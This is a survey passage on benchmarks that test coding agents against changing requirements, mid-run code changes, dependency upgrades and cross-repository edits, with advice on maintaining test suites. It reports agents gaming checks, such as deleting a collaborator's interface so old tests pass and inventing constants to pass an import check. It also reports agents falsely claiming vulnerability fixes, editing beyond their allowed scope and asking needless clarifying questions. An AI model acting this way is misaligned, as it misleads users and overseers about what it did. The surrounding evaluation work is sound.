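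SpecPath does show that one success on a clearly worded request is weak evidence that the agent will succeed again when the same requirements are presented differently. Wu and colleagues suggest an approach they haven't tested, in which agents keep a ledger of requirements, mark each as active, replaced or cancelled, and plan their edits from the active ones.

### Requirements that only accumulate

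In SpecPath, the agent never has to revise code it wrote under an old rule. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that build on their own work. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks from 34 repositories, and each task has two to eight stages. Every requirement stays in force until the end, so `D(t)` is always empty and the specification can only grow.

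One task extends Excalidraw, a drawing program that runs in a web browser. The six stages are:

1. Add a "Grow" menu to a selected shape.
2. Let the menu create a second shape, joined to the first by an arrow.
3. Make the arrow reroute when the user drags either shape.
4. Convert a shape to another type without losing its text, style or arrows.
5. Add blur effects that also appear in exported images.
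6. Let one shape act as a mask that clips the content above it.

By the final stage, clipping has to work with blur, and the arrows from stage 2 still have to follow their shapes. The researchers planned these requests around public feature requests, and the tests measure behaviour a user could observe.

Feng and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a user to return to the agent. One is to add a requirement to the specification, which they call *evolution feedback*. The other is to report that the agent has not met an existing requirement, which they call *completion feedback*. In the Excalidraw task, the user gives evolution feedback by asking for arrows that reroute, and completion feedback by later complaining that an arrow stays in its old position.

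Each task came in three versions. In the first, the agent received the complete specification at the start and had one session to implement it. In the second, it received the requests in stages, with no feedback on its mistakes. In the third, the requests again came in stages, but the agent also received failure reports and had up to two chances to make repairs at each stage. All three versions used the same starting code and final tests. All agents ran in Claude Code, and in the staged versions they kept their files and conversation from one stage to the next.

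The table gives the results from October 2026. Success means that every requested behaviour works at the end and that the project's original tests still pass. The last two columns come from the version with failure reports.

| Model | All at once | In stages | In stages with reports | Failed stages repaired | Working requirements later broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
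| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 12.1% | 1.6% |
| Hy4-Preview | 47.5% | 52.5% | 68.9% | 19.6% | 14.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% | 24.7% | 28.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.1% | 49.2% | 62.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
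| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.1% | 49.2% | 60.7% | 16.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 39.3% | 47.5% | 57.4% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% | 13.0% | 18.2% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 15.4% | 11.4% |

Agents did worst when they had the complete specification from the start. One reason could be that the staged requests divide the work into a sensible order. Le and colleagues wanted to avoid giving this kind of help in SWE-EVO, so they kept each release whole. The agents also did more work in the staged versions. On average they processed 6.9 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) with the complete specification, 12.1 million in stages, and 17.8 million with failure reports. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of receiving requirements gradually from the benefit of having more sessions. An evaluator could separate them by giving the agent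 with the full specification several more sessions to check its work.

The gain from failure reports is easier to trace. Of the 469 successful runs in the version with reports, 369 never received one, close to the 378 successes in the version without reports. So almost all of the improvement comes from the 100 successful runs that did receive one. Again, there was no control in which the agent was only told to try again, so the extra attempts may account for some of the benefit.

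Even with reports, agents fully repaired only 113 of 733 failed stages, or 15.4%. A repair counted only if every requirement introduced so far worked, so one unrepaired mistake can produce several failed stages. For example, Grok 4.6 introduced an error at the second stage of a task on the chat program NextChat, and the error persisted through the remaining four stages while the agent kept adding features. The low overall repair rate partly reflects nine TypeScript tasks in which agents became stuck. These tasks account for 354 of the failed stages, and agents repaired 4% of those, compared with 26% in the remaining tasks.

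Agents were better at new requests. When a request contained information they couldn't have known earlier, they implemented it on the first response 77.3% of the time. But in about one in ten of these successes, some other requirement was still unmet.

To measure whether success lasted, Feng and colleagues followed 642 cases in which a requirement had passed its tests and could be checked again at a later stage. In 73 cases (11.4%), it later failed. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both completed 70.5% of the tasks, but 10 of V4's 62 working requirements later failed, compared with 1 of 62 for V4.1. V4 made up for this by repairing failed stages about twice as often.

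FeatureLoop is less suited to studying very long work because more than half of its tasks have only two stages. The later requests also don't always develop the same feature. The researchers judged that 32 of the 147 later groups of requirements share only the repository or product with what came before. In one task, the user asks for a check on server modules and then for a function that formats durations. An agent could do the second job well even if it had designed the first without foresight. Because no requirement lapses, FeatureLoop also can't show whether agents remove behaviour that the user no longer wants.

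### Recovering requirements from a long history

Agents in FeatureLoop see the whole project unfold, but in practice an agent may take over a project that other people have discussed for months. ReqMemBench, from Wang, Fu and colleagues, simulates this with records from 44 real projects, including software, Word documents and circuit boards. The project histories average 181 messages, and the longest has 1,075. At 349 points in these histories, the agent has to work out which requirements apply, update them for the client's latest message, and decide whether it knows enough to act.

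Of these points, 37, from seven projects, also come with files to edit and tests to run. A build check shows whether the project still works at a basic level, a target test checks the requested change, and a regression check covers earlier requirements. In October 2026, six agents passed all three in an average of 4.95% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 4 of 37. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 2, GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had none. Cutting the history to the relevant messages lowered the average to 2.70%, but the difference was only five successes in 222 attempts.

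None of the agents produced a completely correct list of updated requirements for any of the 312 requests that were clear enough to act on. This measure is extremely strict, because the agent has to divide the requirements in the same way as the annotators and get every recorded detail right, and there is no human score for comparison. An error by Claude Opus 5.5 in one of the circuit-board projects is more informative. The client asked to move a battery connector to the back of the board. The agent first listed the existing layout requirements correctly, including eight mounting holes, but then omitted the whole layout from its updated list, even though the client's message hadn't cancelled it.

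The agents were also too hesitant. Only 37 of the 349 requests needed clarification, so a program that always proceeded would have been right 89% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to that with 79%, while GPT-6 Sol scored 50%. An evaluator who includes ambiguous requests should therefore include plenty of clear ones, and report unnecessary questions as well as missed ones.

To test how much the long history mattered, Wang, Fu and colleagues gave the agents the correct updated requirements in place of the messages. Average success rose to only 8.11%. The pass rate was 96.40% for the build check and 90.99% for the regression check, but 9.01% for the target test. They conclude that agents could tell which requirements to preserve but struggled to implement the change.

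However, the starting projects already passed the build and regression checks, so an agent that changed nothing would score 100% on both and zero on the target test. Claude Sonnet 5 got these same scores. In another attempt at the battery-connector task, GPT-5.6 Sol updated the description of the design but left the circuit-board file unchanged. High regression scores are therefore not good evidence that these agents understood what to preserve.

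The low target scores are also hard to interpret. In this version the agents no longer saw the client's request, so they had to work out what was new by comparing the requirements with the project. Wang, Fu and colleagues checked that each target test failed at the start, but they describe no reference solution that passes it, so some of the tests may reject correct work. Until someone rules this out, ReqMemBench is more useful for its way of recording requirements than for its estimate of how often agents can take over a project.

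### Choices for the evaluator

Scripts differ in when the agent learns of a change. If the agent reads the whole history before it starts coding, as in SpecPath, a failure can come from misreading the history or from ordinary coding errors, but not from code the agent wrote for an earlier requirement. If it learns of a replacement only after implementing the old rule, it also has to find and remove the code for the old rule. An evaluator can run the same task both ways to measure how much harder the second is.

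Requests can be fixed in advance or depend on the agent's progress. Feng and colleagues test the code before each new request and leave out anything that already works. This seldom made a difference, because agents had implemented only 4.5% of later requirements before the user asked for them. In SWE-CI, even the content of the requests depends on the agent's code.

Writing and checking a very long sequence of change requests by hand would take a person a long time, but a program can generate them. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a web server and then modify it through 100 generated change requests, and measured how many the agent could handle before it failed. However, the program can only generate the kinds of changes that its author thought of.

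Evaluators should use failure reports if they want to study how agents respond to correction. Omitting the reports is better for studying how damage builds up, because mistakes then remain unless the agent finds them itself. Reports also reveal some information about the hidden tests. In FeatureLoop, a separate model writes each report from a prepared list of visible symptoms, mentions at most two problems, and never sees the test code. This keeps the reports similar across agents, but the two-problem limit may make a stage with five faults impossible to repair in two attempts. Evaluators should publish the number of reports each agent received alongside its success rate. Hy3 needed about four reports per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol needed fewer than two.

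The evaluator also decides what the agent remembers. FeatureLoop keeps the conversation from stage to stage, while SlopCodeBench keeps only the files. If only the files carry over, the evaluator has to restate any earlier rule that the tests still enforce and the files don't record. If the conversation carries over too, the agent can look up old rules but may also follow one that no longer applies. It may still not see every message, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at a time and some harnesses shorten older material to make room.

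A compromise is to start each stage with a clean conversation and a single up-to-date specification. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each version of such a document an identity and naming the version it replaces, so that two versions are never in force at once. This approach makes it much easier for the agent to work out which rules apply, so it suits evaluators mainly interested in the code.

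Separate memory systems, which store notes from past work and supply them to the agent later, can also affect the result. According to *MemDev-Bench* (2026), these systems sometimes cause agents to fail tasks they solve without memory, and unrelated history tends to make this worse. Giving agents the raw record of their earlier work substantially reduced the number of steps they took. A comparison of models should use the same memory system throughout, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the memory rather than the models.

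## Scripting breaking changes while the agent works

While an agent works on a task, a colleague may edit the same file, someone may upgrade a library, or the test server may stop accepting the agent's login. Evaluators can script these events by applying a patch to the repository, making the package installer deliver newer versions, altering a function that the agent's code calls, or replacing a tool session with one that follows different rules. Unlike the revised specifications in SpecPath, which the agent reads before it starts, these changes can invalidate work it has already done. The results are also harder to interpret, because an agent that fails after a change might have failed without it.

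### Restoring the same moment twice

For *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by splitting each run in two partway through:

1. The agent works normally for a set number of actions. This opening is the *shared prefix*.
2. The evaluator saves the files, the agent's conversation, the available tools, the settings and the counters.
3. The evaluator restores this saved state twice.
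4. In one copy, the *Clean* continuation, the agent carries on without any change.
5. In the other copy, the *Shifted* continuation, the evaluator introduces the change and the agent carries on from there.

The evaluator grades the Clean copy by the original requirements and the Shifted copy by the requirements that apply after the change.

In one case, the agent has to add a power operation to Apache Druid, a database. It reads the code that defines the arithmetic operations, and the evaluator saves the state before the agent edits anything. In the Shifted copy, a collaborator has rewritten how operations are declared. There, GPT-5.6 Sol read the new code and declared its operation in the new way. It succeeded in both copies.

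Two copies of a run that share a prefix can differ only in what happens after it. Comparing two separate runs would be simpler, but the agent might read different files or choose a different design in each before the change arrived.

### Choosing the changes and their timing

Huang and colleagues require a change to be *relevant*, meaning that an agent can fail by ignoring it, and *recoverable*, meaning that the agent can still complete the task with the tools it has.

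They tested each scenario in both conditions before including it. A repair that ignored the change had to pass in the Clean copy and fail in the Shifted one. Two different correct repairs had to pass in the Shifted copy, to guard against checks that accept only one solution. They also confirmed that the checks rejected several deliberately faulty repairs.

The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten in each of 12 families:

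| Family | What changes | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| User's code | The user adds valid code where the agent is editing | Keep that code and finish the task |
| User's interface | The user changes a public interface or data format | Follow the new version and stay compatible where required |
| Direct collaborator | A colleague changes the target code or something it uses directly | Build on the colleague's change |
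| Indirect collaborator | A colleague changes more distant code that the target relies on | Allow for the change and keep the colleague's behaviour |
| Runtime and resources | A process, port, lock or cache changes | Use the live resource without disturbing others |
| Tools and sessions | A tool's login, input format or protocol changes | Use the current version and keep unrelated session data |
| External effects | An operation's real outcome differs from its response | Check the record and undo only what it is allowed to undo |
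| Disclosure | A hidden constraint becomes visible | Meet the constraint under the same goal |
| Corrective feedback | New evidence contradicts an earlier belief or edit | Make the correction and keep it |
| Revised goal | An authorised person changes the goal | Follow the new goal and any old requirements still in force |
| Stale evidence | A result describes an earlier state | Get evidence about the current state |
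| Misdirected evidence | A result belongs to another request, branch or session | Check where it came from |

Depending on the scenario, the agent may receive a message, see different files, get an unfamiliar response from a tool, or learn of the change only if it asks for the current state.

Huang and colleagues used a reference solution to set nine possible times for the change in each scenario. They cut the solution off just before the first action that depends on the change, then spaced the nine times from 10% to 90% of the way through the actions before the cut. If there are 20 such actions, the change can arrive after 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18 actions. The evaluated agents choose their own actions, so after 10 actions one may still be reading files while another has nearly finished.

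Nine positions for each of 120 scenarios give 1,080 pairs per agent, but these are far from independent because the scenarios all come from 23 starting tasks in 17 repositories. The published results have no confidence intervals.

### Checks, paired success and retention

A continuation succeeds only if it passes every applicable check. The task's tests must pass, and the agent must preserve behaviour that is still valid, avoid forbidden side effects, and stay within its budget of one million tokens. In the Shifted copy, the agent must also inspect the current state before its first edit and complete any necessary recovery steps in the right order.

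Some of these checks concern the agent's procedure rather than its code. In a task from scikit-learn, the agent regained access to current information but edited the code without consulting it again. The code passed the original task's checks, but the run failed, partly for this reason and partly because the agent had edited more than it was allowed to. An agent that doesn't look and happens to be right is less reliable than one that looked, but its code still works. Evaluators should therefore report procedural failures separately from failures in the code.

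Huang and colleagues combine the two continuations in two measures:

```
paired success        = pairs in which both copies succeed / all pairs
conditional retention = pairs in which both copies succeed / pairs in which Clean succeeds
```

Paired success also gives credit when the agent verifiably finishes the task before the change arrives, while conditional retention does not. Both averages weight the 12 families equally.

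Huang and colleagues examined 24 cases in detail, all with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent succeeded in both copies in 4 cases, only in the Clean copy in 7, and in neither copy in 13. Ignoring the weights, its paired success is 4/24, or 17%, and its conditional retention is 4/11, or 36%. The 13 cases where it failed in both copies lower paired success but don't affect retention, which counts only cases where the agent succeeded in the Clean copy.

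### Results and what caused the failures

All 17 systems did worse after the changes. The table shows eight of them, with results from autumn 2026.

| System | Clean | Shifted | Paired success | Conditional retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 14.78% | 26.54% |
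| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 8.20% | 25.12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37% | 10.29% | 8.83% | 29.15% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23% | 1.16% | 0.90% | 6.02% |

Agents did much better on some families than on others. Kimi-K3 reached 63.50% paired success when the user added code, and GPT-6 Astra reached 57.30% when a collaborator changed more distant code. No system had any paired success on changes to tools and sessions or on stale evidence.

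Paired success is also zero when an agent can't do the unchanged task, so those zeros don't prove that the changes caused the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed both copies in all four closely examined cases from these two families. To show that the changes caused the failures, an evaluator would need to publish the Clean success rate for each family.

Chance also affects retention, as it affected the results in SpecPath. The evaluator could measure this by restoring the state a third time and running another Clean continuation. Even without that run, the Clean success rate gives a lower limit: if attempts are independent, a repeated Clean run should on average retain at least that share of successes. For GPT-6 Astra the limit is 67%, far above the observed 30%, so chance alone can't explain its losses. For Kimi-K2.6 the limit is only 20.5%, below the observed 34.63%, so this comparison doesn't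 show harm. The fall in its average success from 20.50% to 7.97% is better evidence.

Part of the fall may also come from the extra requirements in the Shifted copy, which an agent could fail even if it had known about them from the start. An experiment by Huang and colleagues with five systems helps separate this effect from trouble adapting. They told the agent about the change, showed it the current state, and removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised paired success by 5.98 to 8.71 percentage points, to between 10.89% and 17.54%.

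Those final scores are low partly because paired success can't exceed the Clean success rate, apart from credit for early completion. One of the five systems, Qwen3.8-27B, had a Clean rate of 13.17%. If that rate stayed the same, its final score of at least 10.89% means that it kept most of its Clean successes. Its main difficulty would then have been outdated information rather than the new requirements. Raising the budget from 4 million to 16 million tokens helped less, adding at most 0.28 points.

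Interrupting an agent can lower its success rate even when its task stays the same. *Switch-SWE* (2026) compares uninterrupted sessions with sessions in which the agent switches between unfinished tasks in the same repository. Switching lowered the success rate of seven agents by an average of 11.5 points, although the main task's requirements and tests were identical. An evaluator who interrupts an agent to announce a change could therefore add a control that interrupts it with a message irrelevant to the task.

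The timing of a change mattered most for the strongest systems. Paired success was 20.05 points lower at the last three positions than at the first three for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.43 points lower for Claude Fable 5.1. It was 2.97 points higher for GLM-5.3-Flash and 2.20 points higher for Kimi-K2.6. Strong agents may have more finished work to revise by the later positions, though the experiment doesn't test this. An evaluator who introduced every change early would have missed much of the difficulty for the leading agents.

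### Other people's edits

One of the closely examined cases comes from Django, which uses *migrations* to record changes to a database's structure. The agent's task was to make Django drop both steps when one migration step adds an index and a later step removes it. While the agent worked, a collaborator added an interface that other parts of the program could also use to decide when steps may be combined.

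GPT-5.6 Sol saw the new interface and at first called it. It later deleted the interface and compared the names of the two steps directly. All 39 original tests passed because they predated the collaborator's change. The run failed a separate check because the interface was missing and the agent had made edits outside the allowed scope.

Anyone who scripts a change needs a check like this. Otherwise, the agent can avoid the difficulty by undoing the change, and the original tests will still pass.

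Sometimes, however, the agent should undo the edit. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, inserted small, plausible edits that conflict with the task, along with a message attributing them to the user. The edit arrives when the agent opens the relevant code. Before using an edit, they ran the fail-to-pass tests on three versions of the code:

- with the edit alone, the tests must fail;
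- with the reference solution alone, they must pass;
- with both, they must fail.

The third condition ensures that an agent can't succeed by adding the normal solution and leaving the bad edit in place.

In August 2026, these edits lowered nine models' success rates on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks by an average of 7.7 points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the conflicting code was still there at the end. Tan and colleagues compared independent runs rather than copies of one saved state, but they repeated each condition three times, which reduces the effect of chance.

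An agent that always discarded other people's edits would do well on SWE-Touch but badly when a collaborator in SWE-Shift adds something useful, and an agent that always kept them would do the reverse. Evaluators should mix edits worth keeping with edits that should be discarded, and give the agent enough information to tell them apart.

### Dependency upgrades that break the program

Library upgrades are a good source of realistic changes because library developers have already made them, and many are known to break programs. For *BUMP*, Reyes, Gamage and colleagues (2024) defined a *breaking dependency update* as a pair of commits that differ only in the version of one dependency, where the project builds and passes its tests before the update but not after it. They collected 571 of these from 153 Java projects. Each comes with one container for the working version and one for the broken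 version, both of which include all the necessary libraries and run offline. They ran each version three times on both Linux and Windows to exclude unstable tests and failures tied to one operating system.

Getting the program to compile again doesn't always complete the repair. *Byam* (2025) describes an upgrade of the logging library Logback in which a language model fixed the compilation error by using a more general logging interface, but a test then failed. The model's edit may have been wrong, or the new version of Logback may have behaved differently in code the model hadn't touched.

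*TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) creates upgrades without requiring anyone to choose library versions by hand. Its package index hides everything released after a chosen date. If that date is set to the date of an old commit, the installer installs the library versions available then, and a later date gives newer versions. Of the Python projects whose tests passed in the old environment, 36.8% had at least one test failure with the library versions available in July 2025.

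A person checked and repaired 100 of these projects. On the same 100, Claude Sonnet 4 made the tests pass in 99% and GPT-5 in 91%. The tasks were fairly easy, since the person had needed less than 15 minutes for 64 of them and the agents could run the tests that decided the result. Some repairs that passed were still wrong, including one in which Claude Sonnet 4 invented constants to get past an import error.

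Agents have much more trouble when the deciding tests are hidden. For *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DepBench from pull requests in which a program had proposed an upgrade and a person had then repaired the code. They separated each pull request into the upgrade, the repair and the changed tests, and kept it only if four combinations gave the right results:

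| Version of the project | Required result |
|---|---|
| Original code with its original tests | Pass |
| Upgrade and new tests, without the repair | Fail |
| Upgrade, repair and new tests | Pass |
| Repair and new tests, without the upgrade | Fail |

The second row shows that the upgrade causes a failure, and the third shows that the failure can be repaired. These two requirements are close to SWE-Shift's conditions of relevance and recoverability. The fourth row excludes tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading anything. Of 4,660 candidates, 203 met all four requirements.

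The best configuration, GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, completed 49.3% of the tasks, and all ten configurations failed the same 65 tasks. GPT-5.5 completed only 34.5% in Claude Code, so the harness had a large effect.

The most common fault was an incomplete repair, which appeared in 36.5% of failed runs. In one task, a library for the code-hosting service GitLab switched its identifiers from the number type `int` to the larger `int64`. GPT-5.5 updated the code that called the library but left a helper function that converted the identifiers back to `int`.

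It can be hard to say what an agent should preserve. In another task, adding one to the largest allowed integer returned a number before a database library was upgraded and produced an error afterwards. GPT-5.5 added code to keep the old result, and this code failed the hidden tests. The library's upgrade guide documents the new behaviour, but the agent was only asked to do the upgrade, and a user might reasonably have wanted existing calculations to keep working. An evaluator should state in the request which behaviour is supposed to change.

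Agents can score much higher on well-known upgrades. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 95 major upgrades of ten popular libraries and gave the model about ten source files for each. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 87.4% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 passed 81.1%. Adding the library's raw release notes lowered these scores to 73.7% and 57.9%. The agents couldn't run the program or its tests, so they had no way to check which notes mattered.

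However, two of the reported figures seem inconsistent. Yang and colleagues report that Codex without release notes passed 83 of 95 tasks, but made no edit on 21. Only 12 tasks failed, so at least nine of those 21 would have passed without a repair, unless one of the figures is mislabelled.

Agents can also pass a project's tests by avoiding the upgrade. In *VulnBump*, Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues (2026) had agents perform 307 upgrades that fix security vulnerabilities. An upgrade passed only if the libraries installed, a new security scan showed that the vulnerabilities were fixed, the project built, and every test that had passed before still passed.

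In October 2026, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 59.6% of the upgrades without help and 77.5% when it received the results of a security scan. A specialised agent using the same model passed 90.2%. If the scoring had left out the security check, all three setups would have scored between 92.8% and 93.8%. In 107 of the unaided agent's 124 failures, the vulnerability was still there, and in 70 of those the agent had claimed to have fixed it.

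The comparison between agents needs some caution because the researchers work mainly at Snyk, which makes both the specialised agent and the scanner used to determine the result. Regardless of which agent won, an evaluator who upgrades a library during a run should check at the end that the agent hasn't restored the old version.

All of these upgrade benchmarks present the upgrade at the start. To introduce the upgrade during a run instead, an evaluator could give the agent an unrelated feature request, copy the saved state partway through, and install the newer library in only one copy. DepBench's separate upgrade files or TimeMachine-bench's adjustable date would make this fairly easy. The evaluator would still need a reference solution that includes both the feature and the repair.

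### Changes that must agree across repositories

Sometimes a change in one repository works only if another repository changes too. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 171 such tasks, nearly all involving two repositories. One concerns oauth2-proxy, which handles logins, and Higress, which directs network traffic. When a login session was renewed, the programs merged several cookies into one header and the login failed. The fix requires oauth2-proxy to keep the cookies as a list and Higress to send each one separately.

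To confirm that both changes are necessary, the researchers tested every mixture of old and new versions. Two repositories have four mixtures:

```
old oauth2-proxy + old Higress   → fail
new oauth2-proxy + old Higress   → fail
old oauth2-proxy + new Higress   → fail
new oauth2-proxy + new Higress   → pass
```

With *N* repositories there are 2^N mixtures, so the one task with five repositories required 32.

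In results from November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 58.48% of the tasks, the most of the five models tested. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 52.63% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 50.29%. When only one of the two repositories needed editing, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate was 64.55%. Chen and colleagues take the difference as evidence that joint changes are harder, but a task with two parts also has more chances to fail, as with FeatureArc's stages. If the model succeeded on each part independently 64.55% of the time, it would complete both about 42% of the time, well below the observed 58.48%.

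The causes of failure are better evidence of trouble with coordination. Incompatible changes between repositories were the main cause of 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures and 29.2% of DeepSeek's.

CrossSWE supplies only the repositories involved in the task. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up to 20 others, so the agent has to work out which ones need changes. The best configuration in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, completed 42.5% of 120 tasks, although it got at least one repository right in 83%. In one failure, the agent was supposed to add a feature to Sentry's libraries for Go, Python and Ruby, but changed only the Go version.

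In another case, the agent changed both the program that sends an error report and the program that receives it. Both programs used plain text, but the task required structured data. The agent's own tests were also written for plain text, so they passed. An evaluator can catch this kind of mistake by testing each program against the reference version of the other, as well as testing the agent's two versions together.

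CrossSWE's mixtures could also supply changes to introduce while an agent is running. For example, while the agent works on Higress, the evaluator could install the new oauth2-proxy in one copy of the saved state. The existing tests show that the old Higress fails with the new oauth2-proxy and that a compatible version is possible.

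## Writing tests that accumulate and checking that they are right

Hidden tests accumulate over a sequence of changes. A faulty test therefore does more harm than in a single task, because the evaluator runs it again at every later stage. If one stage in twenty had a test that rejects correct work, and these stages were spread at random, about 40% of ten-stage sequences would contain at least one such stage.

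### Deriving tests from the specification

Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own solution, so these tests may depend on details that are not in the request. For FeatureLoop, Feng and colleagues instead had coding agents write new tests from a specification, and people reviewed the result. For each group of related requirements, the specification lists what the user does, what must and must not happen, which earlier behaviour must remain, and which choices are left to the implementer.

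Separate agents write the tests and the reference solution, and neither has access to the other's work. By default, the two agents use models from different families. If one agent wrote both, it could build the same misreading of the specification into each, and the tests would still pass. With separate agents, a misreading by one usually causes a test to fail.

Someone then has to decide whether the test or the solution is wrong. Feng and colleagues correct a faulty test without changing the solution, and a faulty solution without changing the tests. If the specification is ambiguous, they issue a new version and redo the later steps. This stops anyone from quietly loosening a test until a faulty solution passes. It doesn't help when the test writer and the solution writer misread the specification in the same way, which is one reason for the human review.

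*Multi-step SWE* (2026) takes its expected results from material that predates the benchmark and that the agent can also consult. Some of its tests compare the agent's output with that of a standard program, such as the SQLite database. This makes the right answer hard to dispute, but new features often have no existing program to compare with.

For some new features, the evaluator can test a relation between two results. For example, FeatureLoop includes checks that exported data can be imported again without loss. Such a check needs no known output, but export and import functions that both return their input unchanged would pass it, so the evaluator should add at least one case with a known output.

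### Adding the tests for a new stage

Suppose the evaluator has a reference version of the program for every stage. The tests for stage *i* then go through these steps:

1. Write the tests from the specification for stage *i*.
2. Run them on the reference version for the previous stage, where they must fail.
3. Run them on the reference version for stage *i*, where they must pass.
4. Retire or rewrite any older test that the new requirement contradicts.
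5. Run the remaining older tests, and the project's original tests, on the reference version for stage *i*. They must all pass.
6. Run the new tests on every later reference version, where they must pass for as long as their requirement applies.

In FeatureLoop, requirements never lapse, so Feng and colleagues can state the rule for new tests in two lines:

```
Z(g, i−1) = 0
Z(g, j)   = 1    for every stage j ≥ i
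```

Here `g` is a group of requirements that first appears at stage *i*. `Z(g, j)` is 1 if the reference version for stage *j* passes all the tests for that group, and 0 otherwise. The first line shows that the tests detect missing work. The second shows that the later stages are compatible with stage *i*, so the evaluator isn't asking for the impossible.

The rule applies to a group's tests as a whole, so a group of three tests satisfies the first line if one fails, even if the other two would pass on any program. An evaluator should therefore also look at each test individually. A test that fails at the right time may still be weak, because any test that calls a missing function fails, whatever it was meant to check.

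FeatureLoop's test suites grow from an average of 102 lines of code at the first stage to 402 at the last. However, 57.4% of its requirement groups have only one acceptance check, so partly correct work could pass.

### Retiring tests that have become wrong

When a user can withdraw or replace a requirement, the set of tests has to change in the same way as the set of requirements in SpecPath:

```
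T(i) = (T(i−1) \ R(i)) ∪ N(i)
```

Here `T(i)` is the test suite for stage *i*, `R(i)` is the set of retired tests, and `N(i)` is the set of new tests. A rewritten test counts as one retired test and one new test.

Take the program that exports tables. At stage 1, the user asks for values separated by commas and for rows in their original order. At stage 2, the user asks for the column names on the first line. The suite now contains three tests:

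```python
# Stage 1
def test_separator():
    assert "Ada,36" in export(people)

def test_order():
    text = export(people)
    assert text.index("Ada") < text.index("Lin")

# Stage 2
def test_names():
    assert export(people).splitlines()[0] == "name,age"
```

At stage 3, the user asks for semicolons instead of commas. A correct program now writes `name;age` and `Ada;36`, so two of the old tests fail:

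| Test | Reference version, stage 2 | Reference version, stage 3 | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_separator` | Pass | Fail | Retire it and add a test for `Ada;36` |
| `test_order` | Pass | Pass | Keep it |
| `test_names` | Pass | Fail | Change the expected line to `name;age` |

If the evaluator kept all three tests unchanged, an agent that followed the request would appear to have caused two regressions, while an agent that ignored it would appear to have caused none.

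`test_names` needs more care than `test_separator`. The user still wants the column names, and the test fails only because its expected output contains a comma. If the evaluator deleted the test, an agent could drop the column names at stage 3 without penalty.

An evaluator working from a real project's history could automate this step by discarding every old test that fails on the developers' next version, but this would also discard `test_names` and any test that fails because the developers broke something by accident. It is safer to look for the sentence in the new request that justifies each change. When *Multi-step SWE* replays behaviour recorded from an original program, it adjusts the expected results only where the instructions document a change.

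Forgetting to retire a test is easier to notice than deleting one by mistake. If `test_separator` stays in the suite, the reference version fails at stage 3. *EvoCode-Bench* runs the reference solution at every round, so it would catch this. A mistaken deletion causes no failure, so someone has to read the suite to find it. *EvoCode-Bench*'s reviewers check whether every assertion follows from a current requirement, and whether later rounds preserve every requirement that the user hasn't explicitly replaced.

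A retired test can still help diagnose a failure. If `test_separator` passes on the agent's code at stage 3 and the semicolon test fails, the agent probably left the old behaviour in place.

### Unstable tests

Unstable tests, which may depend on timing or a network connection, produce more false failures the more often the evaluator runs them. A test that fails at random in 2% of runs would fail at least once in about a third of 20-stage sequences.

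Three trial runs beforehand, as in SWE-Milestone, catch the flaky tests that fail most often, but a test with a 2% chance of failing at random would pass all three runs 94% of the time. Rerunning failed tests during grading is more efficient. If the random failures are independent, the same test would fail three times in a row only about once in 125,000 attempts.

Rerunning a failed test and accepting any pass can hide a fault in the agent's code, which may work only some of the time. Running the same test equally often on the reference version helps to show whether the test or the agent's code is unreliable. If the test fails intermittently only on the agent's code, that code is the more likely cause.

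Tests can also become unreliable after publication, when the libraries or services they depend on change. Datacurve revised DeepSWE, its benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, for this reason in June 2026. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed unstable tests from some tasks, corrected dependencies that had drifted, and began grading each submission in a clean environment. Overall pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version.

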